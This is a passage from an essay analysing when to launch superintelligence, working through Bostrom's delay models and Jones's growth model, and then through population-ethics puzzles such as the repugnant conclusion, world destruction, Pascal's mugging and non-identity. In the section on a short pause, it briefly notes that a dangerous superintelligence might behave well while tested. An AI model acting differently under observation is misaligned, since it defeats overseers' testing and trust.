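In Bostrom's next model, the risk shrinks as researchers make progress on safety, and the question is when to launch. Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer for everyone who lives to see it, but some people die before it happens. If the risk shrinks at a continuous rate *r*, these two effects balance when it has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19% as the level of risk at which to launch. If the risk starts at 50%, the best policy is to wait 9.4 years and then launch with a 19% chance that everyone will die.

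The following delays come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column after the second keeps the earlier assumptions and adds another.

| Starting risk, and how much of it safety work removes each year | All years of life count equally | Later years count 3% less per year | Life after AI is twice as good | Extra years matter less the more one has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
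| 5%, removing 10% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 20%, removing 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No delay | 1.1 years |
| 50%, removing 1% | No delay | 29 years | No delay | 4.4 years |
| 50%, removing 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, removing 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80%, removing 1% | 14.3 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

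Delays are short when safety work is very fast, because it is soon finished, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Most people alive today would die before the 76-year delay in the last row ended, so in effect only the few who survived would take the gamble.

Discounting favours waiting in the second column because most of the benefit of a successful launch would come centuries from now, while the years people might lose are the next few decades. If life after AI would be much better as well as longer, discounting can have the opposite effect, since impatient people want the better life to start soon. Even an infinitely good future wouldn't always justify launching at once. With a 3% discount rate and safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting is still worthwhile if the risk is above 34%, because it makes people more likely to reach that future.

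The last column takes into account that ten more years mean more to someone with thirty left than to someone with 1,390. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from research in health economics, but the value he uses is not very cautious. Without discounting, someone with these preferences would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining years, whereas many people would refuse a 5% chance.

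A simplification in the model also overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. At that rate, about 205 million people would die next year, more than three times the number he gives elsewhere in the paper. The real rate is lower because most people alive today are young or middle-aged, and most of them will die decades from now. Putting Barnett's rate of 0.83% into the formula lowers the risk at which to launch from 19% to about 7%. It also lengthens the best delay in the second row of the table, under the simplest assumptions, from eight months to around ten years.

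With that correction, the formula is almost the same as Barnett's test: waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than the share of people who will die during the year, which is 0.83%. If waiting cuts the risk by a tenth each year, a 20% risk falls by 2 percentage points in the first year, which is enough to justify the wait, but a 2% risk falls by only 0.2 points, which is not. Barnett has said that speeding up looks better for existing people if the risk is below about 15%, but at 15% the same rate of progress would remove 1.5 points in a year, so waiting would be better for them. The size of the risk therefore matters less than how fast a pause would reduce it, which nobody has measured.

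### Young and old

People alive today have conflicting interests in when AI is launched, because their chances of living to see a later launch differ. The 25-year-old in Barnett's example has about a 0.2% chance of dying in a given year. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, then by the formula he should wait until the risk falls to about 1.4%, while someone with a 5% yearly chance of dying should want to launch at 32%. If the risk today is 20%, an immediate launch would be best for the second person but much worse for the first than waiting.

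Bostrom points out that poor and unhappy people also have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain. Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. If the old, the sick and the poor count as worse off, this favours an earlier launch than the table suggests. The same weighting could favour a later launch for someone who thinks that a person who has reached seventy has already had a full life. On that view the young are worse off, because they might not reach seventy, and extra centuries are worth little to anybody.

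Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people see little value in great age because it now brings illness and loneliness, which AI might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. The patients clearly wanted to live, but the study didn't measure how much a healthy thirty-year-old would risk for a chance of reaching 1,000.

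Concern for relatives complicates the conflict between old and young but doesn't end it. A grandmother may want AI launched later for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want it launched earlier for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out, but they might not, because many old people would refuse to have their grandchildren run a one in five risk of death for their sake.

### A short pause near the end

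Safety work may also go faster at some times than others. Until superintelligence is technically possible, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have the real system, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for failures and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom assumes that progress would then be extremely fast for weeks or months and fast for about another year, before slowing as the easier problems ran out.

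With these assumptions, the best plan in many of Bostrom's scenarios is to pause for some months or a few years after the system exists and before anyone puts it to wide use. It can even be worth speeding up the earlier work to reach the productive stage sooner, a combination Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also adds safety tests to the model. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so it usually passes. Such tests can distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help if decision-makers are willing to launch early after a run of good results and wait after bad ones.

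The late burst of progress is an assumption. Researchers plausibly learn more from the real system than from weaker ones, but a dangerous superintelligence might behave well while people were testing it. The plan is also hard to carry out, because accelerating is easier than stopping. A company can pause on its own only until its competitors catch up, and Bostrom puts the present lead at a few months. A longer pause needs governments, and he lists many ways that could go wrong. For example, work might move to military projects or less careful countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Anyone who follows his advice to accelerate but then can't pause will have brought the danger closer without gaining any safety.

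Medical progress that didn't depend on superintelligence would also change the timing. Bostrom says that if people became confident that the decline caused by ageing would soon slow by 90%, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most people could expect to live that long. One commenter on the paper complained that he never estimates how likely this is, although he models the rate of safety progress in great detail. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing bodies for later revival, would be a good way to lengthen the best delay. He added that longevity research had been slow so far and that few people had shown interest in being frozen.

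### Jones's model of growth and risk

In Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, a utilitarian planner decides how many years to run an AI that makes the economy grow faster but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The planner's choice depends very strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

A simple version with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose incomes grow by 10% a year while the AI runs, each year brings a 1% chance of extinction, and a year of life at today's income is worth six times what a person consumes in it. If *c* is income as a multiple of today's, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c* under one common assumption. Another year of growth then adds 0.1 to the value of every later year, however rich people already are, while the risk lowers the expected value of each of those years by 1% of 6 + ln *c*.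 The gain and the loss are equal when ln *c* = 4, which takes forty years. By then people would be 55 times as rich as today if they survived, and the chance of extinction along the way is 33%.

Suppose instead that the value of extra income falls faster as people get richer, so that a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c*. This is also 6 at today's income, but it can never rise above 7. The planner should then stop after four and a half years, when incomes are 57% higher and the total risk has reached about 4%. Both assumptions are reasonable descriptions of how people value money, but the planner accepts more than seven times as much risk under the earlier assumption as under this one.

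Jones found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Rich people may gain little from more wealth but still value extra years of life. If each extra year is as good as the last, doubling everyone's remaining life would justify a risk of up to 50%, even for people who wanted no more money. This is why Bostrom's thresholds are so high. The case for hurrying depends mostly on whether AI would greatly extend life, and faster growth alone is a much weaker reason to risk extinction.

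### A chance that all die, and the certain death of most

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the probability of doom in his model could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A commenter thought this undermined the whole argument. If launching superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years, average life expectancy would be the same as if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone those years. Most people would find the certain death of 97% monstrous. The commenter argued that the gamble is worse still for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because it would probably leave no survivors, while a surviving 3% could rebuild.

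He added that the problem remains in the more careful models. If the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by 5% a year, launching when it is still 32% maximizes life expectancy.

Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. There might also be reasons to treat a lottery in which someone kills people differently from letting technology advance, and some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These are good replies, but they appeal to moral considerations that the models leave out. If it matters whether someone kills people or lets them die, it should also matter when a company launches a system that it believes has a 32% chance of killing everybody.

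Doom in these models means death, but several commenters thought that an AI, or people in control of one, might keep others alive in conditions worse than death. Another commenter doubted that everyone would get to live longer. If only the rich could afford the treatments, most people would bear the full risk for little of the benefit. Either possibility lowers the risk that existing people should accept, though nobody in the discussion estimated by how much.

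### What existing people care about

Many people alive today want their children to have good lives and the world to go on after they die, and even a person-affecting view can count those wishes. Several commenters objected that Bostrom's models measure only the length and quality of people's own lives.

One of them suggested testing how much this matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's original model then allows a delay of nearly eleven years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. A modest concern for future generations is therefore enough to change the recommended delay, although more people die before the launch, roughly 9% of those alive now at Barnett's death rate.

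Another critic called the person-affecting stance sociopathic, comparing it to that of someone who doesn't mind killing others to live longer. That is unfair to a view that counts every living person equally. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to benefiting their present citizens than to benefiting all possible people over future eons, and that they often leave large debts to their successors. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He expected almost any politician to be horrified by universal infertility, even if everyone alive could live out a happy life. This seems right, so a calculation about length and quality of life can't by itself show what present people would choose.

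Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. He leaves the impersonal value of future generations for later work, along with digital minds and other unusual considerations. In the comments, he said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it might be one voice in a "moral parliament", where a person unsure about ethics gives several theories a share of the votes.

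### Who should decide

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that these disclaimers are enough. He says Bostrom has greatly influenced his thinking about AI. But he also says that although Bostrom can distance himself from his conclusions by calling them mere calculations, Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish these calculations first. When a commenter elsewhere predicted that people would quote Bostrom's paper as a general case for acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said much of his other writing had the same problem.

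Häggström also thinks that most people would reject the gamble. He expects that, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they wouldn't accept even 1%. This is a guess about public opinion, and people might answer differently if they were dying. But he is surely right that anyone who justifies the risk by appealing to people's interests can't then ignore what those people say they want.

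His main demand is for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't ask for everyone's agreement because that would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes too far. He calls Bostrom's silence about consent "shockingly elitist". The omission is more noticeable because Bostrom compares launching AI to surgery, and a surgeon has to ask the patient before operating. Answering a similar complaint in the comments, Bostrom said that the patient does make the final decision, but that one can still analyse the choice to help her make it. He added that the process for deciding when to launch AI will probably not be morally ideal, so it is useful to know whether each group should want to push for an earlier or later launch.

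People who want faster AI development can reply that nobody asks the dying whether they consent to a delay. A defender of the paper compared a government that bans AI research to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. His opponent answered that a cancer patient can sue a factory that gave him the disease, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. A government that imposes a ban is more like the gunman than the retired scientist, because it stops people who want to continue. But the surgeon endangers only his own patient, while a company that launches superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who would rather keep the forty years they have left.

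## Cases where adding up welfare leads to conclusions most people reject

If we count only the length and quality of people's lives, launching an AI with a 32% chance of killing everybody can come out as the better choice. Critics of utilitarianism think adding up welfare leads to absurd conclusions in many other cases too, and Nozick's utility monster is one of their older examples. They argue that nobody should therefore rely on it when thinking about human extinction. This doesn't follow automatically, because total utilitarianism combines several claims, and the argument for reducing extinction risk may not need the one that leads to those conclusions.

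### Lives barely worth living

Total utilitarianism ranks ten trillion people who each have a lifetime welfare of 0.2 above ten billion who each have 100, because the larger population has 2 trillion units of welfare in total and the smaller has 1 trillion. This is an example of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that however good the lives of ten billion people are, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

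Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, compared the larger population to a vast heap of bottles with a single drop of milk in each. He had once suggested that muzak and potatoes might be the only good things in such lives, but he later found this too simple, because people like us could make even that life fairly good by composing long poems or thinking about intellectual problems. He instead asked readers to imagine beings with much simpler minds, and mentioned the slight pleasures of cows munching grass and lizards basking in the sun.

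The conclusion follows if every life worth living makes the world better by an amount that doesn't depend on how many such lives there already are. Enough tiny additions will then exceed any fixed sum. But rejecting total utilitarianism isn't enough to avoid the conclusion, because other arguments lead to it from claims that most people find attractive. One of Parfit's arguments uses three worlds, the first with ten billion people.

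| World | Welfare of ten billion people | Welfare of a million times as many others |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | They don't exist |
| Raised A Plus | 101 | 95 |
| B | 99 | 99 |

Raised A Plus seems better than A, since ten billion of its people have more welfare than anyone in A and the rest also have very good lives. B seems better than Raised A Plus, since it has the same number of people and more total welfare, shared equally. So B is better than A. The same reasoning leads from a world where everyone's welfare is 99 to one where it is 98, and so on down to a world where it is 1.

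Parfit avoided the repugnant conclusion by denying that B is better than Raised A Plus. The best things in life are slightly worse in B, and he thought that when two outcomes differ in kind, they may be only "imprecisely" equal. Imprecise equality doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next. For example, being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor might be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, but the fairly successful writer clearly does worse than the slightly more successful one. Similarly, a long series of worlds could get worse overall even if no single step is a change for the worse. Parfit admitted that it was implausible to deny that B is better than Raised A Plus, but he found the repugnant conclusion harder to believe.

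Others have proposed that a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold, and subtracts value if it falls short. Suppose the threshold is 10, and the value of each life is its welfare minus 10. Ten billion people at 100 are then worth 900 billion, and ten trillion at 0.2 are worth minus 98 trillion. This avoids the repugnant conclusion, but ten billion people in agony at minus 100 each are worth only minus 1.1 trillion. The view therefore ranks a world of torment far above a world of lives barely worth living.

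In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers, including Zuber and Venkatesh, published a joint statement titled *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They hold that a theory isn't inadequate merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that research on population ethics should stop treating avoiding it as the central goal. They take no position on total utilitarianism, or on whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour.

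They agree on this for different reasons. Some think our intuitions about the case are unreliable, because we can't grasp very large numbers, or because we picture a life barely worth living as a bad one. Parfit had already answered the point about numbers, writing that we don't need to imagine ten trillion people to understand the belief that no number of them would be enough.

Another of their reasons is that rival theories have similar implications. Suppose that a trillion animals have already lived, with an average welfare of minus 1, and we can now add either of the populations above. Adding ten billion people at 100 raises the average to zero. Adding ten trillion at 0.2 raises it to 0.09, so a utilitarian who ranks outcomes by average welfare must also prefer the ten trillion.

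Zuber and colleagues also suggest that the huge population may never be a real option. This is true of Parfit's series of worlds if the population grows a million times larger at each step, because the last world then contains about 10⁶⁰⁴ people, more than any galaxy could hold. But ten trillion is far smaller than Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ digital minds, and a civilisation able to create such minds might have to choose between more lives and better ones.

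The statement is good evidence that experts don't think the conclusion disqualifies a theory. It is weaker evidence that they are right, partly because the signatories include prominent longtermists such as MacAskill, Ord and Greaves. Parfit himself moved towards their position. In a 2017 paper, he called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because we can't justifiably reject strong arguments just by saying that their conclusions are implausible.

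The case for preventing extinction doesn't need the premise that quantity can always make up for quality. On nearly every view in this debate, a future with people is better than one without if their lives are good enough. On Parfit's own view, each extra life worth living adds value, without any upper limit. If the bar above which a life adds value is set at 10, a future of lives at 100 is still well worth having, although a future of lives at 5 would be worse than none. A longtermist who rejects the repugnant conclusion therefore has to show that future lives would be good, and can't assume that a large enough number of mediocre lives would make up for their quality.

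### Killing and replacing everyone

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that ethics should demand the elimination of suffering instead of the promotion of happiness. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. If reducing suffering is all that matters, the ruler has a duty to use it.

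Negative utilitarianism, which aims only to minimize suffering, seems to imply that a ruler who could painlessly kill everyone should do so. Smart thought this wicked, but granted that the objection didn't quite work against Popper, who also had principles against tyranny and intolerance. Smart believed that ordinary utilitarianism does better because it can count the happiness the victims would have had.

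In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) answers that ordinary utilitarianism has the same problem if the killer can replace the victims. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described this replacement argument in 1984, but according to Knutsson, academics have barely mentioned it since. The following figures illustrate the argument with the future welfare of each person alive, or of that person's replacement.

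| What the ruler does | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alone | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| Kills everyone painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kills everyone and creates an equal number of new beings | 51 | 10 | 41 |

Both the negative and the total utilitarian choose to kill everyone. The negative utilitarian creates nobody, while the total utilitarian creates the new beings, for a gain of one unit of welfare each. The total utilitarian would do this even if the present world were a paradise, as long as its replacement was slightly better.

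This follows from two claims together. The first is that a unit of welfare counts the same whoever enjoys it, so a newcomer's happiness can make up for the happiness a dead person has lost. The second is that only the outcome makes an act right or wrong.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen raised a much milder version of the same thought with Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major donor to effective altruist causes. Bankman-Fried accepted the description "fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian". Cowen suggested that a utilitarian shouldn't spend much on making lives longer, because getting people to have more children increases welfare more cheaply. Bankman-Fried agreed, and said this was why life extension research didn't appeal to him much. A donor who prefers births to longer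 lives doesn't kill anyone, but still treats people as replaceable.

Utilitarians can reply that killing everyone would almost never be the best option in practice. The killer might fail, or the new beings might turn out to be miserable, and there are usually strong reasons to compromise with people who want something else. Knutsson accepts that these reasons are serious but points out that a negative utilitarian can use them too. He also thinks they might not always apply. Someone might one day be confident enough about what an AI would do to let it replace us, and building such an AI would attract less suspicion than breeding a deadly virus.

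Utilitarians can also say that people get better results if they refuse to kill and never calculate whether killing would do more good. Knutsson answers that the best habits differ from person to person, and that a president, dictator or head of a company might do more good by being willing to make an exception. Even if everyone should have the habit of refusing, the theory would still count the killing as right when it produced more welfare.

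He concludes that people who reject negative utilitarianism because of Smart's ruler can't then adopt total utilitarianism without explaining why its version is less bad. He doesn't claim that this refutes total utilitarianism, but he finds its version worse, because we tend to accept killing more readily when it prevents harm, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, than when it creates extra benefits. His judgment probably partly reflects his belief that happiness above a neutral level doesn't exist. Most people think it does, and would say that the ruler destroys an enormous amount of it.

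Total utilitarianism could justify killing everyone without replacing them if the future would contain more bad than good. Knutsson quotes two specialists who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from minus 10 to 10. They gave beef cattle 6 and 2, but caged hens minus 8 and minus 7, and hens greatly outnumber cattle. If ratings like these applied to the whole future, total utilitarianism would also justify using Smart's weapon.

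The practical replies are good enough to guide any real decision, but under the theory, mass killing would still be right in principle if it increased total welfare. To rule this out, a utilitarian has to accept that killing people is wrong even then. She can still think that more welfare makes an outcome better, and the case for reducing extinction risk needs only that claim, because research on AI safety doesn't involve killing anyone. A rule against killing would strengthen the case, since it would also forbid the most direct way of replacing us.

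### Tiny chances of enormous value

A stranger asks for $100 and promises to use his secret powers to create 10²⁰ happy lives in return. You think there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that he is telling the truth. Giving him the money would then create an expected 100,000 lives, while spending it on malaria bednets would save 0.025 lives. If you decide the odds are a million times lower, he can promise a billion times as many lives.

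Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth betting on. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* explains that Eliezer Yudkowsky invented the case as an unsolved puzzle and wasn't advising anyone to pay the mugger.

The chances don't have to be tiny at the start. Later in the same interview, Cowen offered Bankman-Fried a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected value of the world by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds, the expected value is about 1.22 times what it was at the start (1.02¹⁰), but the chance that anything still exists is about 0.12% (0.51¹⁰). After a hundred rounds, the expected value is about seven times what it was at the start, and the chance of survival is about 6 in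 10³⁰.

Bankman-Fried had said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means caring only about its expected amount. In response to the game, he first asked whether the two Earths would be in separate universes, since otherwise people might have settled the second one anyway. When Cowen told him to assume the second Earth was a real gain, he accepted the bet as a pure hypothetical. Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

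Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, returned to this exchange when Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud. Kaplan had described him as willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on earth. A utilitarian has plenty of ordinary reasons not to spend her customers' money, so the crime doesn't show that risk neutrality is false. But it is reasonable not to want someone who would accept that coin flip to have the power to make it happen.

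Refusing such gambles has a drawback too. In Beckstead and Thomas (2023), *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket only 0.1% less likely to work. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

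A theory of how good such prospects are can say three things about this, and Beckstead and Thomas show that it must say at least one of them:

- It can be *reckless*, and prefer a tiny enough chance of a large enough payoff to any certain good. Philosophers also call this fanaticism.
- It can be *timid*, and hold that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, could make up for a slight fall in its probability.
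- It can deny that betterness is transitive, so that a ticket can be better than the one before it at every stage without the last being better than the first.

If the theory isn't timid, then for any ticket there is a better one with a slightly lower probability of a larger payoff. A finite number of such steps can reduce the probability from certainty to any positive number, however small. If betterness is transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

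An example from the Global Priorities Institute shows how timidity can go wrong, even if some of it may seem sensible. In the example, someone refuses to walk to the shops because a car could hit her, and stays home until she runs out of toilet paper. A timid theory needn't be that cautious about everyday risks, but at some point it gives a similarly small risk more weight than any possible benefit.

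Total utilitarians become reckless when they multiply value by probability, because a sum of welfare has no maximum. The most natural fix is to cap value. Suppose that a world with *T* trillion units of welfare has a value of *T*/(*T* + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If our world has 1 trillion units, its value is 0.5, and doubling its welfare would raise that value only to about 0.67. Cowen's bet then has an expected value of 0.51 × 0.67, or about 0.34, which is less than 0.5, so we should refuse it.

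Now consider a choice between creating 1 trillion units of welfare for certain and taking a 10% chance of creating 99 trillion. If nobody else has ever existed, the certain option is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.099. But suppose distant galaxies already contain 100 trillion units that we can't affect. The certain option then adds about 0.0001 to the value of the world and the gamble adds about 0.0005 in expectation, so we ought to gamble. It is very odd that the right choice should depend on the happiness of aliens we will never meet. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid theories generally have this kind of problem.

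Hayden Wilkinson, a philosopher who defends fanaticism, developed a related objection to rejecting it, which Russell (2021) examines in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. Wilkinson calls it the Indology objection, after the study of ancient India. Someone who rejects fanaticism may know that she would prefer the gamble whatever she learned about the lives of people in the ancient Indus Valley, yet have to prefer the certain option until she does the research. This seems irrational, since she could skip the research and adopt the preference she knows she would end up with.

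It is also hard to believe that there is a limit to how bad suffering can be. Parfit thought that additional suffering would never matter less, and Beckstead and Thomas similarly doubt that the badness of extra years of misery has a limit. But someone who limits the value of happiness without limiting the badness of suffering is still vulnerable to a mugger who threatens to torture 10²⁰ people instead of promising to make them happy.

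None of this makes it sensible to pay the mugger. Recklessness conflicts with other principles that seem obvious, such as the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is sure to turn out better. Beckstead and Thomas argue that even people who are unsure about recklessness must act recklessly if they give it any chance of being right and weigh moral theories by their probability, as many philosophers recommend. The best utilitarian reply is therefore that every theory about risk has some unacceptable implication, so utilitarians aren't alone in lacking a solution.

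Cowen's bet is still a problem for people who use expected value to argue for caution about AI. A risk-neutral total utilitarian wants to avoid extinction because of the value it would destroy, so she should accept a 49% chance of it in return for a 51% chance of doubling that value. She is cautious about AI because she can wait. On Bostrom's 2003 figures, a few decades of delay would lose almost none of that value, so she has no reason to launch at a 49% risk if safety research could bring it down to 5%. If she came to believe that the risk could not be reduced any further, total utilitarianism would require her to take the gamble.

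### Infinite worlds

The calculations so far assume that total welfare is finite. Knutsson mentions that the universe may be infinite. If it is, it could contain infinitely many planets with happy people on them, and total welfare would be infinite. Destroying one of those planets would leave the total unchanged. If only the total matters, it would then make no difference whether humanity went extinct.

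If there are also infinitely many miserable planets, there may be no total. Suppose each happy planet counts as +1 and each miserable one as −1, and we add them alternately. Grouping them as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … gives zero, but grouping them as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … gives one. We could also reach infinity by counting two happy planets for every miserable one, since we would never run out of either.

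A utilitarian can reply that she only needs to compare what differs between her options. If saving humanity adds welfare on Earth and changes nothing elsewhere, the world in which we survive is better. This comparison is enough for almost any choice a government will face, including how much to spend on AI safety.

Adding up welfare doesn't work for every comparison. Suppose nine people in ten are happy in one infinite world, and nine in ten are miserable in another, with different people in each. Both worlds contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, so we could match every happy person in one with a happy person in the other, and do the same for the miserable. This suggests that the worlds are equally good, but most of us would insist that the mostly happy one is better. We could get that answer by starting at some point in space and counting outwards, but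 then a world's value would depend on where people were located, which total utilitarians think has no moral importance.

Beckstead and Thomas also show that a reckless theory must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any certain finite good. A total utilitarian who gives full weight to small chances would then judge AI safety mainly by how it affects the odds of infinite value, perhaps through some unknown physics or a religious afterlife, and the 10³⁸ lives in Bostrom's estimate would no longer affect her decision. She could hardly dismiss infinite payoffs as too unlikely to matter while arguing that small chances shouldn't be ignored. Beckstead and Thomas say it isn't entirely clear how much difference this would make in ordinary situations.

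Common-sense morality has less difficulty with infinite worlds, since killing eight billion people wrongs them no matter how many others exist. But anyone who thinks that better and worse outcomes matter, including people with person-affecting views, needs some way to compare such worlds. The problem is therefore a weak reason to prefer another theory of value to total utilitarianism, and the case for reducing extinction risk can rest on the difference our survival makes locally.

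### A bad theory can still support a good policy

If total utilitarianism approves of killing and replacing everyone, and doing so would be wrong, then the theory is false. Its other implications may still be true, just as ancient astronomers who believed that the Sun goes round the Earth could predict eclipses quite well. Refuting the theory removes whatever support it gave to reducing extinction risk, but more modest moral claims might still support the same policy.

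A more modest view than total utilitarianism can support reducing existential risk from AI. Someone who thinks that value has a ceiling, that new lives can never justify killing, and that lives barely worth living add nothing can still value the lives of people today and the good lives that might follow. If an AI catastrophe would kill eight billion people, lowering its probability by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, not counting future people.

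She isn't giving in to Pascal's mugger either. In the surveys of machine learning researchers, the median estimates of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad were 5% or more. Homeowners routinely insure against fires that are much less likely than that, and the chance that a stranger has magic powers, as the mugger claims, is far smaller still. The estimates could be far too high, but that is a dispute about evidence, not about how to treat tiny probabilities.

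A decision should depend, though, on the chance that acting will prevent the disaster. For a whole society, this chance could be fairly large. If 10,000 researchers would together reduce the risk from 5% to 4%, paying for their work has a one in a hundred chance of preventing the disaster. The average chance for each researcher is one in a million.

*A response to Matthews on AI Risk* quotes the writer Rob Wiblin, who compares this sort of work to volunteering in an American presidential election. He puts a volunteer's chance of changing the result at between one in 100,000 and one in ten million, and says he has never heard anyone dismiss campaigning for combining a low probability with a high payoff. The comparison is fair for the researchers just described, provided their combined work would reduce the risk by a percentage point.

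The article was replying to the journalist Dylan Matthews, who doubted that anyone could know this. He had heard people at a conference argue that reducing risk from AI was worthwhile however small the chance of success, and he objected that nobody can tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ from one of 10⁻⁵⁰. The article answered that being unsure how much good the research would do is no reason to think its chance of success is that small. A commenter defended Matthews, pointing out that the evidence doesn't establish any particular lower limit on the chance that a $1,000 donation would succeed, and that the research might even bring dangerous AI closer.

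Suppose that $10 billion of research would reduce the risk by one percentage point. On average, each $1,000 would then have a one in a billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. That is much lower than the campaign volunteer's chance, but a million times higher than the larger of the probabilities Matthews mentioned. This estimate depends on the assumed effect of the research, and the commenter is right that a donor could be funding useless or harmful work. She should treat that concern as she would with any other charity, by looking at what the researchers do and whether it seems to help.

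Some people prefer to ignore any probability below a certain threshold. If each of the 10,000 researchers ignored a one-in-a-million chance, none of them would do the work and the risk would remain at 5%. Anyone who discounts small probabilities should therefore consider what a group can achieve as well as what each member adds. In a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities would protect us from Pascal's mugging but would not defeat longtermism.

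Looking at the combined effect of everyone's efforts doesn't justify every longtermist calculation. Bostrom's hundred million lives came from cutting the risk by one part in a hundred million, and if everyone together could achieve only that, there is no larger effect for each person to share in. The largest longtermist figures also depend on scenarios that may be very unlikely, in which our descendants fill the galaxy and the risk of extinction falls to almost nothing. Someone who uses these figures to argue that AI safety is worth more than all spending on the world's poor needs something close to recklessness, but a government doesn't need it to want to reduce a 5% risk to 4%.

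## Cases where common-sense morality runs into trouble

Someone who gives up total utilitarianism because it would allow killing and replacing everyone still has to decide what we owe to people who aren't born yet. Ordinary moral judgments about this question conflict, and principles philosophers have built from them can lead to conclusions as hard to accept as the utilitarian ones.

### Harm without victims

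Parfit's risky energy policy was not worse for any of its victims, because they would not have existed without it. Parfit (1984) names this puzzle in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, and traces it to the fact that a child conceived a month earlier or later would have been a different person.

In another of Parfit's examples, a community can either conserve or deplete its resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for a few centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. The number of people is the same under both policies. The figures below are illustrative levels of lifetime welfare.

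| Policy | People in the first few centuries | People in later centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 60 | 60 |
| Depletion | 65 | 30 |

Like the energy policy, Depletion is not worse for the later people, whose lives are still worth living. It is also better for the people who choose it, so a strict person-affecting view favours it, though most people think it is clearly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes this as a conflict between three intuitions, at least one of which must be rejected: that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for someone, that giving a person a life worth living doesn't make things worse for that person, and that choices like Depletion are wrong.

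Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live in either of two outcomes, the outcome whose people are worse off is worse, even if they are different people. This principle gives a reason to reject Depletion without adding up anyone's welfare. But it doesn't apply when the numbers differ, and far fewer people will ever live if humanity goes extinct than if it survives.

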